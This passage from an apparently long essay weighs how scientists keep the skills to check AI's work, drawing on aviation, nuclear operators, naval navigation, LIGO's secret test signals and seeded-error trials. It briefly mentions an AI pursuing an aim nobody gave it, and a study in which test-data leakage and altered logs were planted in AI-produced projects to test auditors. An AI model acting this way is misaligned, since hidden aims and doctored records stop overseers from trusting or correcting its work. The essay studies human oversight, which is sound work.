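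If scientific skills fade in the same order, the supervisor with the bird counts might still be able to type a line of analysis code after years of using an agent, but he might struggle to decide which analysis to run or why a result looked wrong. Testing only whether he could produce working code might overstate how much skill he had kept.

Casner and colleagues also found that pilots' performance on some of the thinking tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying. They suggest that pilots may keep these skills better if they actively supervise it. This partly supports the moving-up view, since a scientist might keep her judgement in practice by following an agent's work closely. The study can't show that engagement caused the difference, because more capable pilots may also be more attentive. Staying engaged may also be hard, given Bainbridge's doubts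 about how long anyone can watch a machine that rarely fails.

Gan and Gan describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has tried to get pilots to practise flying by hand. In 2013 it cited an increase in manual flying errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and in training. A working group from government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year. But in 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying, and was not well placed to find out how often they did it. The FAA therefore couldn't tell how far pilots were following its advice or whether it worked.

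Recent practice seems to matter. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted how well they flew a precision approach by hand better than total flying experience did. If the same is true of scientists, twenty years of analysing data would not guarantee that the supervisor could still do it well. But pilots who enjoy flying by hand may both practise more and be better at it, which could partly explain the result. Because the approach relies heavily on hand control, the study also suggests that hand skills fade somewhat, even if they last longer than thinking skills.

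The regulator has one firm rule about recent practice. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly. The rule is easy to enforce and requires little extra flying, because the aircraft has to take off and land anyway. But counting landings is a poor test of whether a pilot could work out the aircraft's position if the map display failed.

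A laboratory that recommended occasional work without AI could repeat the regulator's mistake. People would probably skip the practice when a deadline was close, and after a few years nobody would know how much they had done. Keeping a log of who analysed which datasets without AI would take little effort, though it wouldn't measure their skill.

### Reactor operators have to practise

Nuclear power has the strictest rules of these professions. According to Gan and Gan, American reactor operators must perform their duties on at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before working unsupervised again. All licence holders also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

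The rules address several ways of losing a skill. Regular shifts keep operators familiar with the plant as it is now, but most shifts are uneventful, so operators also practise abnormal events. The annual test checks whether the practice has worked, and operators returning after a long absence must work under supervision before they resume their normal duties.

The minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, or about 11% of a full-time job. The operators spend those hours running a power station, so the extra cost is mainly for simulators, instructors and the time spent on tests. A scientist could likewise practise on a real analysis that the laboratory needs, and lose only the time that AI would have saved. If two people in a laboratory of ten spent 11% of their time this way, it would take up about 2% of the laboratory's working hours.

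It is hard to tell how well the rules work, because every American operator has to follow them and there is no comparable group that doesn't practise. The minimum number of shifts also measures only how much operators practise, whereas Gan and Gan argue that such rules should aim for operators to maintain a stated level of performance without the tool until help arrives.

Simulation may work well for science, because giving someone an old dataset with a known fault costs much less than building a copy of a power company's control room. Gan and Gan cite evidence from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But exercises can omit the odd cases found in real work. A student who practised only on tidy teaching datasets might never see a form on which volunteers had left blanks instead of writing zeros.

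### Navigating by the stars

Before satellite navigation, naval officers worked out a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun or a star above the horizon with a sextant, noting the exact time, and using printed tables to turn the measurements into a position. The US Naval Academy dropped this method from its required teaching in the late 1990s because GPS was quicker, easier and far more accurate. It brought the method back in 2015, with about three hours of teaching, mainly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals.

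Three hours is enough to show officers how the method works, but probably not to make them good at it. The wider Navy had also stopped its training in 2006 and resumed it for ship navigators in 2011, so it ended up with some specialists who had more training and many officers who knew roughly what the specialists could do. This is close to Appiah's idea that a reserve skill need only exist somewhere in the system.

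The Navy could restore celestial navigation quite easily because the gap was short, merchant officers had kept learning the skill, and textbooks explained every step. Officers could also compare their answers with GPS to see how far off they were. Few scientists practising without AI would have such a convenient way to check their work.

A laboratory could keep only one or two people in full practice and give all its students a few hours on how an analysis works and where it tends to fail, so that they would at least know when to ask for help. After three hours on field data, the student with the bird counts might well have known to ask what a blank cell meant, even if she couldn't have written the analysis herself.

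### Relearning a lost material

Written instructions are not always enough. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on a programme to refurbish ageing nuclear warheads. The programme needed a material that the government had last made in the 1980s. The government had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to do it had retired or left. Problems relearning the process cost $69 million and delayed the programme by at least a year.

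Keeping the skill would also have been expensive. In an invented example, ten specialists costing $300,000 a year each, including their equipment, would have cost $60 million over twenty years, almost as much as the $69 million spent relearning it. But better records might have avoided much of the trouble for far less, and the $69 million doesn't include any harm the delay did. Still, letting a skill lapse and paying to recover it can be reasonable if people can wait a year and the recovery succeeds, as it did here.

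In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons designers relied heavily on tacit knowledge, which people carry in their experience and judgement and have not put into words, equations or diagrams. They drew on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with designers. They argued that if design work stopped and the designers had nobody to pass this knowledge to, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the weapons instead of copying them, although it would at least know that such weapons were possible.

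Civilian scientists also depend on tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded using only written descriptions. The laboratories that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one.

A laboratory can protect some of what it knows by writing it down. One sentence explaining what a blank cell means in the bird survey would have let an AI agent use the data correctly. It is much harder to write down how an experienced ecologist recognises a suspicious set of counts. People with such knowledge have to pass it on while they are still working, and their students have to do enough of the work themselves to learn it.

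### Which case is most like a laboratory?

These professions differ in how quickly they need the skill, and this largely determines how many people have to keep it.

| Skill | Who keeps it | How people check that they still have it | How soon they may need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding adenomas without AI | Every endoscopist who may have to work without AI | Detection rates on days without AI | The same day |
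| Flying without automation | Every airline pilot | Recent landings and simulator checks | Within seconds |
| Handling an abnormal event at a reactor | Every licensed operator | Annual test and practice events | Within minutes |
| Navigating by the stars | Ship navigators, with a few hours' teaching for others | Exercises in training | Within hours |
| Making the warhead material | Nobody, until the government needed it again | No check | Within months or years |

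Every pilot has to be able to fly manually, because pilots can't send for an expert when the automation fails. During an AI outage, most laboratories would be more like a ship that has lost GPS in the open sea, since scientists can usually put off a decision for a week and find someone who knows the old method. One or two people who stay in practice might be enough, perhaps shared between several laboratories. Scientists who have to act quickly, such as those who run a clinical trial or track an epidemic, would need more people who could take over at once.

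Experts on call are less useful when an AI gives wrong answers without any sign of trouble. The closest comparison is colonoscopy. When the AI fails to mark an adenoma, the doctor gets no warning and has to notice the growth during that procedure. The supervisor also had no warning when he read the agent's code, but he had a week instead of a few minutes. The extra time would have helped only if something had made him suspicious or if he routinely checked the data.

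Hospitals can measure this kind of skill more easily than laboratories can. They see hundreds of similar patients, so they can notice a fall in the detection rate within months, even without knowing which adenomas doctors missed. A laboratory may analyse only a few very different datasets a year and not know how many contain mistakes. It would need to test people on work with known faults, as power companies test operators with simulated emergencies.

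A laboratory could also copy how reactor operators return to work under supervision. A scientist who had used agents for several years might work through an analysis with a colleague who still did such work without them, before anyone relied on her to check results alone. Forty hours might be enough for someone who once had the skill, though nobody has tested this in science. It would probably not be enough for the student, who would be learning it for the first time. Both would need such a colleague, and the warhead programme had hardly any people like that left when it tried to restart.

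## If AI were always right, would anything be lost?

Pilots and reactor operators practise because their machines may fail, and the insurance view rests on the same worry about AI. Heidari and Mohseni of Carnegie Mellon University argue that people should go on leading research even if AI does it better. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. It could supply a vaccine against a new virus, and people would be right to use it. But nobody could explain why the vaccine worked, or carry on if they lost the oracle.

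They assume that AI does the main work of science more efficiently than people can, with fewer errors and less bias, which is slightly weaker than assuming it is always right. They make this assumption so that their conclusion will still hold as AI improves. They don't assume that AI shares human values.

Suppose the agent that analysed the bird counts now reads the blank cells correctly. It reports that the species is declining because farmers have started spraying the fields where the birds collect insects for their chicks, and it is right. The supervisor and his student could accept the report and move on.

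### What Heidari and Mohseni want science to keep

Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding of the world", which people pursue to serve their own ends and values. Understanding differs from knowledge. The student can know from a reliable source that spraying harms the birds, but to understand it she has to grasp for herself how the spraying causes the harm. Understanding is collective if the members of a community grasp everything between them, even if no one member does, and durable if each generation passes it on to the next.

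Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities. Comprehension means people can explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment means they can challenge the claim and reject it if necessary, for example by asking whether a run of cold springs could have killed the insects instead. Capability retention means the community can keep using the skills needed for this without depending wholly on a particular AI system. Heidari and Mohseni think people will often be able to comprehend AI's results, and that heavy reliance on AI is more likely to erode the other two abilities.

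From this aim they derive a test with two parts for deciding whether to delegate a task to AI:

1. Human understanding: the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so in the future.
2. Human direction: accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

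The result of the test depends on the kind of work. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, most of the understanding comes from putting the studies together, so AI can search for them. In ethnography, researchers learn about people by spending time with them, so having AI do this part would change the research.

Heidari and Mohseni allow the most delegation in checking whether results reproduce, because such checks don't by themselves produce new understanding. They would let AI find and fix errors, provided the researchers understand the work and any fix that changes a result, but they want beginners to diagnose errors themselves until competent. A laboratory that followed them could leave most routine checking to machines. On the insurance view, the priority is nearly the opposite, because people should keep their skills mainly so that they can check results.

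They distinguish verified findings from understood ones to deal with results that arrive faster than people can absorb them. If a field experiment confirmed that spraying caused the decline, that finding would be verified, but it would be understood only once some ecologists could explain, defend and contest it. Authors who report a result that AI found would have to state whether any human can explain why it holds, and authors who rely on an unexplained result would have to say so. Funders would pay for people to explain findings, starting with those whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that bear on what people want from science.

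### Which reasons survive if AI is reliable?

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for valuing understanding. It is intrinsically valuable, as an achievement worth having for itself. It is instrumentally valuable, because people who understand something can anticipate, diagnose and correct failures. It is also necessary for self-determination, because a society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

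Even once AI is reliable, the instrumental reason still applies, because people also need to know that it is reliable. A good record doesn't rule out that an AI will fail on new kinds of data or pursue an aim nobody gave it. Ruling these out requires a check that doesn't depend entirely on the AI. But Heidari and Mohseni accept that if people could verify that AI shared their aims, the instrumental reason would matter less, while the other two would matter as much as before.

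Part of the instrumental reason would remain even if AI were always right, because a company can withdraw a perfect AI as easily as a faulty one. Keeping copies of the system or using several suppliers might protect against this at a lower cost than keeping people in practice. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) lists further uses for theories that people can follow, such as suggesting new hypotheses by analogy and connecting findings from different disciplines. An AI that outperformed scientists at the core tasks of science would presumably do these things better too.

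It is less clear that self-determination requires scientific understanding. A town deciding whether to restrict pesticide spraying needs to know how the restriction would affect birds, crops and farmers' incomes. If a reliable AI told the residents the consequences of each option, they could vote without knowing how the pesticide kills insects. But they would still have to know what to ask. If none of them understood how pesticides spread, they might not think to ask about fish in the river. An AI that reported every relevant consequence without being asked would remove much of this problem, but the residents would then rely on its judgement of what was relevant to them.

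Heidari and Mohseni base the human-understanding part of their test on the intrinsic and instrumental reasons, and the human-direction part on self-determination. If people could confirm that AI was reliable and shared their aims, the case for requiring human understanding of its results would rest largely on the intrinsic reason. That case would depend heavily on how much people value understanding for its own sake, which measuring AI's error rates cannot settle.

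### A cure that nobody understands

People who put results first see little reason to worry about losing human understanding. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, describes a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao. An AI produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial (a large test on patients), but no human understands how the AI found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it. Critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it. Hullman reports that people who hold this view dismiss concern for human understanding as gatekeeping or nostalgia.

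Some philosophers have also given understanding a minor role. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, so every correct new result counts as progress. According to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Carl Hempel went further and treated understanding as merely a psychological by-product of science.

Heidari and Mohseni would let the patient have the treatment. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium, a psychiatric drug, without one. An AI-found cure could likewise enter the scientific record as verified but not yet understood, while researchers tried to explain it. The patient's case is therefore no objection to their test, which restricts only what scientists may call understood.

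Anaesthesia also somewhat weakens their argument. They say that using what nobody understands has a drawback of its own, because people give up the ability to anticipate and contest the consequences. But doctors could measure what a dose did, watch the patient and stop without knowing the mechanism. Trials and careful records gave them a good deal of control. The loss of control would be more serious with something that people couldn't easily test or stop, such as a change to the climate.

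Requiring scientists to understand AI's work would still have a drawback, because researchers who are explaining one cure aren't looking for another. In an invented example, a disease kills 40,000 people a year, and scientists would find a cure six months sooner if they left the whole investigation and its interpretation to AI. Insisting on understanding each step could lead to 20,000 more deaths. Heidari and Mohseni would let scientists set aside the requirement to understand during such research, but only if the stakes were exceptional and the people affected or their representatives approved the decision democratically. Scientists would have to disclose the decision and prioritize explaining the results later, and people would keep control of the research's aims.

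This is a sensible concession, but it may be much larger than they intend. Many diseases kill tens of thousands of people every year, so much medical research could count as exceptional. The objection that cures would come more slowly succeeds against any general rule that people must understand research as they do it, but it has less force against explaining the results afterwards.

### Depending on experts and on machines

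Another objection is that scientists have never understood most of what they rely on. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 years of human labour, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists then split into five groups to analyse the data, and one group spent about 60 years of labour on a third of it. Many of the physicists wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the paper.

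Hardwig concluded that people can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it. If Ann has evidence that a particle lives for a certain time, and Ben has good reasons to think she has done the necessary work, then Ben has good reasons to believe her result. He may not be able to follow her evidence, and it would usually be irrational for him to overrule her. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or the community as a whole knows it and no single member does.

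This seems to make dependence on AI ordinary. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when scientists depend on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the work, and others can question that person and hold her accountable. Hardwig gives them some support, because he argued that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the necessary evidence. If Ben relies on Ann, and Ann relies on an AI whose reasoning nobody can follow, it is unclear who that person is.

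Philosophers disagree about whether this matters. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that researchers are widely thought to need trust in one another, which is possible only between agents who can answer for their actions. That account doesn't cover reliance on opaque AI. Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, argues that scientists don't have to trust AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, as they would a colleague. It is enough that trustworthy researchers have properly tested the system and found it reliable for the purpose. Trust then rests on people who have evidence about the system's record, though not about the particular protein.

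Ortmann's answer seems sufficient for knowledge. People rely on a thermometer with a good record even if they can't explain how it works. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) also argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge although it doesn't reveal the principles behind its success. Heidari and Mohseni concede that reliability may suffice for knowledge, and appeal instead to understanding as a separate aim. The difference they identify between Ann and AlphaFold2 is real, but it matters only to someone who already accepts that aim.

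If AI is the better judge, people's ability to contest its claims also becomes less useful. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that when an AI is a proven authority on a question, its output should replace the user's reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. A supervisor who kept overruling a nearly infallible agent would mostly introduce mistakes. Even when his objections no longer helped correct a result, he might still learn a lot about it by finding out why they failed.

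Heidari and Mohseni argue against a possible proposal to let AI systems join the scientific community so that their understanding would count. They say that understanding which stays inside a machine can't help people explain, predict or contest anything. Their position is consistent, but people who care only that somebody or something understands won't find it persuasive. It also leaves open the easy remedy of having the AI explain itself.

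### Has science always lost understanding?

Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers can do by hand what their statistical software does. Science survived these losses, so a critic can ask why AI should be different. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when some people stopped doing a task, others usually came to understand it, such as the specialists who wrote the software. Even the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem followed a strategy that people had designed. AI, by contrast, can take over a task and leave no one who understands it.

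This is a real difference, but people have sometimes lost understanding completely and recovered it when they needed it, as the American government did with its warhead material. An AI that could explain everything it had done might make recovery easier, though recovery might be harder if nobody was left who could follow the explanation.

Heidari and Mohseni also point out that earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can do the whole research cycle, including the checks people would have used to find its errors. This is a serious worry about the AI systems of 2026, but a much weaker one if AI hardly ever makes errors and people can confirm that. It therefore adds little to the part of the argument that is meant to hold even in that case.

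### Would a perfect AI know what people want?

Scientists and funders rarely consult the people their work affects, so an AI might also choose research questions better than they do. Heidari and Mohseni compare choosing these questions to holding an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, the prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI systems that gather people's preferences and propose research agendas, but they want named people to endorse the proposals for reasons they can state and to have real power to reject them.

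The comparison is convincing about the goals of research, but it gives little support to preserving unassisted skill. Voters can choose a government without being able to write a budget, and the residents near the sprayed fields can say how much they care about birds without being able to fit a statistical model, so people could keep the right to direct science while losing most of the skills for doing it.

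### Can people learn to understand from an AI?

Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain real understanding with AI's help. They think it matters less whether a researcher used AI than whether she can explain and defend the work without it. In their own paper, for example, Heidari reports that she wrote the thesis and first draft herself, but that Claude suggested the wording of the central definition and the two-part test, which she adopted with minor changes. On their view, this is acceptable if she can explain and defend that wording without Claude.

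Defending a result requires some unassisted skill, but not necessarily the skill to produce it. According to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. For example, an ecologist who understands why an island's bird population stops growing can say that removing half the nest sites would make it level off at a lower number. An examiner could ask a student for such predictions whether the student had learned from fieldwork, a lecturer or an AI.

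Some evidence suggests that experts can learn new ideas from a machine. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, in which chess grandmasters studied concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess system, by solving puzzles rather than listening to explanations. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it was hard to judge how fully. The physicist Mario Krenn fears a future in which computers find solutions that physicists can't understand, but he also thinks that tools, possibly AI-based ones, could break those solutions into manageable pieces.

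The grandmasters didn't have to discover the ideas themselves, so understanding a result doesn't always require having produced it. But they still had to work out the puzzles, and they were already among the best players in the world. Their success doesn't show that a beginner could learn chess, or ecology, in the same way.

Heidari and Mohseni are more cautious about beginners. They want early-career researchers to do the parts of research that build skill without AI until their seniors judge them competent, partly because of the experiment in which AI assistance left programmers worse at finding errors. This recommendation depends on evidence about how people learn. If AI tutors could make students just as good at explaining and contesting results, the requirement to understand would give no reason to make them work without AI.

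How much independence the community needs is also ambiguous. Heidari and Mohseni define capability retention as not being wholly dependent on "a particular AI system". Scientists who could switch between several rival systems might meet that definition without having much unassisted skill. In mathematics, however, Heidari and Mohseni expect far more, asking that people be able to reproduce an argument without the machine. Meeting that standard would protect people if every AI system became unavailable at once. But understanding may not require it, since plenty of people understand proofs they couldn't write out from memory.

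### Feeling that one understands

People are poor judges of their own understanding. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett give reasons to expect trouble even with error-free AI. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn of a kind of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They describe three illusions:

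- A scientist may think she understands a phenomenon more deeply than she does, for instance because an AI model predicts it with 97% accuracy.
- She may think she is exploring every hypothesis she could test, when she is exploring only those that suit AI tools.
- She may think that an AI has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its developers and training data.

In some experiments, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported, without any basis, that they understood it better themselves. Other studies found that people mistake what they can look up on the internet for what they know, and that students overestimate their knowledge after answering test questions with AI. Scientists may be harder to fool about results in their own fields, which these studies didn't test. Still, the findings suggest that the student could read the agent's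 clear and correct account of the insects and mistakenly believe she could defend it.

Messeri and Crockett argue that better models won't remove these illusions. This seems right for the illusion of depth, because people can read a correct explanation as unthinkingly as a wrong one. Research could also keep narrowing. If agents are very good at analysing existing counts, ecologists may ask more questions that counts can answer and spend less time watching nests, where they might notice behaviour that nobody had thought to record. A very capable AI could look for neglected questions, but only if someone wanted it to and told it to.

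The illusion of depth is also a problem for labels such as "understood", since authors might sincerely apply them to work they don't understand. Heidari and Mohseni would test the claim in talks, oral examinations and replies to reviewers, where people have to answer without the AI. Messeri and Crockett suggest, as a possibility for further study, that the risks may be low when scientists use AI within their own expertise, for example to write code they could have written themselves given enough time. If so, scientists would have a reason to keep their unassisted skills even if the AI were always right.

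### When the surroundings discourage practice

A student who notices that she has stopped understanding her own results may find it hard to fix this. In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, the philosopher Ferdman (2025) thinks it is a mistake to rely on individual willpower. She distinguishes skills such as coding or basket-weaving, which people may lose harmlessly, from core human capacities, which include the capacities to know, create, form relationships and make an effort. People develop these capacities slowly, by practising with others who value them. Ferdman calls an environment "capacity-hostile" if it offers few occasions for such practice and discourages people from looking for more.

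Her main example is the AI assistant that plans people's lives, but a laboratory could fit the description. If it always has an agent ready and rewards only finished papers, the student would have to fall behind her colleagues to practise. Her supervisor might stop teaching analysis because nobody seemed to want it. Heidari and Mohseni suggest changes that would make practice easier to choose. Students would do analyses live in their qualifying examinations, universities would give credit for mentoring, and funders would accept the time it takes as a legitimate cost.

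Ferdman's reason for caring about these capacities would hold even if AI never made mistakes. She argues that the value of standing on the summit of Mount Everest comes from having climbed it, so someone who arrives by helicopter misses most of that value. Shah makes a similar claim about doctoral study in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science*, valuing it for how it changes the student as well as for the dissertation. But a mountain rescue team should take the helicopter, and much medical research is like a rescue in that the result matters more than how people reach it.

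Ferdman also leaves it unclear which scientific skills deserve protection. She lists coding among the skills that people may lose without harm, while reasoning about evidence belongs to the capacity to know. The student does both when she analyses the bird counts. The student could perhaps give up coding and exercise the same capacity by designing a field experiment. Ferdman's argument would then support giving the student some kind of demanding work, but it would not require her to keep the skills that earlier ecologists had.

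### How many people, and how much money?

Heidari and Mohseni don't say how many people must understand a finding. Suppose each person who understands it has a 30% chance of leaving the field within ten years without teaching anyone else, and that these chances are independent. With one such person, there is a 30% chance that nobody will understand the finding after ten years. With three, the chance is 2.7% (0.3³), and with five it is about 0.2%. A handful of people may therefore be enough, as long as they don't all work in the same laboratory, since it could close.

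Understanding AI's findings would be harder across a whole field. If 100 researchers can each study five new findings a year well enough to defend them, and each finding needs three such people, together they can cover about 167 findings a year. That is 17% of the findings if AI produces 1,000 verified ones a year, and 8% if it produces 2,000. Researchers would have to choose carefully which findings to study and leave most unexplained. Teaching by AI could help each person understand more findings, which may be a better use of money than having people repeat the work by hand.

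Heidari and Mohseni also don't say what share of research money should go to understanding. They admit that money spent on explaining results that already work can't pay for finding new ones. They give funders an order of priority but don't say when to stop spending, and part of that order would serve little purpose if AI were reliable, because few findings would then fail. The human-direction part of their test gives the public authority over research priorities, so an informed public could vote to spend very little on explanations. But Heidari and Mohseni hold that other aims may compete with understanding in particular cases but can't replace it, which would rule out spending nothing.

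The right share probably varies by subject. Most people want a cancer drug that works and would be glad of an explanation later, but an explanation is most of what they want from research on the origin of the universe.

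## How could one find out which skills validation depends on?

How much people value understanding is for them to decide, but researchers can measure whether a skill keeps errors out of science. To find out whether a skill is load-bearing, they need to know how many more errors people miss without it, and how many of those no other check would catch:

extra errors that get through = serious errors made × fall in detection × share that other checks miss

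Validation doesn't depend on a skill, however long it took to learn, if people detect just as many errors without it or if other checks catch everything they miss. The result holds only for the kind of work tested and only at that time, because a better AI checker can make a skill unnecessary and a new kind of data can make it necessary again.

### Should autonomy decide instead?

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes a different criterion. It holds that people should avoid losing fundamental skills, the ones that make individuals or communities autonomous. These include the general ability to make informed decisions over a lifetime and the skills a community needs to decide things democratically. The paper adds abilities that it claims AI cannot simulate at all, such as moral thinking.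 On this view, it is fine to use a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator, but not to ask a language model whom to date or have it write one's first academic essay.

The paper offers four arguments: people can become unhealthily dependent on AI, an electromagnetic pulse could disable the machines, autonomy is valuable to people, and people have a right to an open future. Philosophers usually understand this right as young people's claim to reach adulthood with important choices still open. Most of these arguments would hold even if AI never made a mistake, but validation can depend on a skill only if there are errors for that skill to catch.

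The two criteria can therefore pick out different skills. Keeping a cell culture free of contamination may be load-bearing in a biology laboratory but has little to do with autonomy. Weighing evidence before voting on research priorities is a fundamental skill, even if it never exposes a mistake in a paper. The fundamental skills criterion is also hard to apply within science. Writing analysis code and reading it could both help people make informed decisions, so the criterion doesn't show which one the student with the bird counts needs. The criterion seems more useful for deciding what every citizen should learn than for deciding which skills a laboratory should pay to maintain.

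### Planting errors

The most direct test is to plant known errors, called seeded errors, in otherwise sound work and measure how often checkers find them. Gan and Gan suggest planting errors such as an unsuitable statistical test or a reversed sign in analyses that people have already verified. To test the skill that mattered in the bird analysis, a researcher could take a correct analysis of similar counts, change one line of code to discard the zeros, and rerun everything so that the paper matches the faulty code.

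The trial needs people with and without the skill, and each group has to work both with and without AI. Here is an invented example of the results it might produce.

| Share of seeded errors detected | Without an AI reviewer | With an AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| People with the skill | 60% | 90% |
| People without the skill | 30% | 82.5% |

The skill raises detection by 30 percentage points without AI but by only 7.5 points with it, because the AI reviewer catches three-quarters of the extra errors the skill helps people find. A laboratory that looked only at the left-hand column would overrate the skill. If it looked only at the bottom right-hand figure, it might conclude that its people were doing well enough and miss what the skill could add.

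To test whether validation depends on a skill, researchers could randomly assign students to learn either that skill or something else for the same number of hours, and then compare how well the two groups validate results. This would be better than comparing experienced analysts with people who have never analysed data, because those groups will also differ in age, general ability and knowledge of the subject. Researchers can't remove a skill at random from people who already have it.

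A trial of code reading also has to give the checkers the code, since people who see only the paper cannot use that skill. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) planted errors in projects that AI research systems had produced. In some, it let the training data include the test data, so that a model's score partly reflected cases it had already seen, and altered the logs to match. It then gave auditors either each project's paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

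Participants should also check many sound analyses, without being told which ones contain errors, because someone who expects an error in every analysis will look harder than usual.

### LIGO's secret signal

Physicists have run a test of this kind on themselves. The two LIGO observatories in the United States and the Virgo observatory in Italy search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one directly. According to LIGO's account, the data analysts agreed in advance that a few chosen colleagues could secretly add false signals to the data. These colleagues might add none, one or several, and would put the answer in an envelope for everyone to open after the analysis.

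On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors. The scientists on duty knew it might be false but treated it as real and asked partners with telescopes to look for an afterglow. Over the following months, hundreds of scientists examined the evidence. They searched records from seismometers, microphones and other instruments for a disturbance that could have affected both sites, and found none.

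They also worked out how often noise alone would produce such a signal. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011) explain the method in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*. The analysts shifted one detector's data in time against the other's by more than a real wave would need to travel between them, so any signal that still matched was a coincidence. Repeating this with many different shifts gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of data, in which five coincidences were at least as strong as the signal, or one every 40,000 years. Because they had searched six categories of event, they divided that interval by six and got roughly one in 7,000 years.

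The collaboration wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee reviewed the work, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was false. They then removed the data containing it from the analysis.

The exercise tested every step from the first alert to the final vote, while the participants thought they might have made a historic discovery. In a talk for LIGO (2017), a member of the collaboration recalled that it had made the group agree for the first time on how much evidence a detection required. It also left them wary. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, they had to ask whether it was another test, and learned that nobody had set up an injection team.

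Secret signals can also reveal a check that rejects good results. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes two earlier injections. A data-quality rule rejected one of them because of high seismic noise at one observatory. This led the analysts to examine more closely how the surroundings affected the detectors.

However, a single success is weak evidence of how often people would succeed. A team that found only half of such signals would have had an even chance of passing the 2010 test. To measure the success rate, Abadie and colleagues added large numbers of simulated signals to the data and counted how many the search recovered at different distances. A laboratory could likewise plant many errors in exercises to measure how often people detect them, and occasionally plant one secretly in ordinary work to find out whether people use their skill there.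 The LIGO test also doesn't show which of the physicists' skills mattered, because it had no comparison group that lacked a particular skill.

### From test results to a measure of skill

A trial with seeded errors gives two figures for each person: the hit rate, which is the share of faulty analyses she flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound ones she flags. Gan and Gan combine them into d′, the measure of how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work:

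d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.282 for 90% and −1.645 for 5%. Suppose a suspicious reviewer flags 80% of faulty analyses and 30% of sound ones, while a cautious reviewer flags 60% and 5%. The suspicious reviewer catches more errors, but her d′ is about 1.4 (0.84 + 0.52), while the cautious reviewer's is about 1.9 (0.25 + 1.645). The cautious reviewer is better at telling faulty analyses from sound ones, and would catch more errors than her colleague if she were equally willing to object.

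In Gan and Gan's model, skill is d′² − 0.25, where 0.25 is the d′² that people without special training would score. With false alarms held at 5%, detecting 90% of errors takes about 3.4 times as much skill as detecting half of them.

| Errors detected | d′ | d′ squared | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 + 1.645 = 1.645 | 2.71 | 2.46 |
| 90% | 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.926 | 8.56 | 8.31 |

The value of d′ rises by only 78%, but the model measures skill as the square of d′. If one look at an analysis gives a d′ of 1, reaching 2 takes four independent looks. Reaching 3.4 times the skill doesn't necessarily take 3.4 times as much practice.

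Gan and Gan would also test the AI alone on the same cases. If staff score 2.71 in squared units without the AI, and the AI scores 6.25 alone, their combined score should be the sum, 8.96. If it is only 7, either the AI and the staff rely partly on the same evidence, or the staff don't make full use of the AI's output, perhaps because they defer to its verdict when they should weigh it against their own. If the laboratory repeats the AI's test on new cases from current work, a fall in its score can reveal the kind of failure that otherwise goes unnoticed.

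### How many errors would a trial need?

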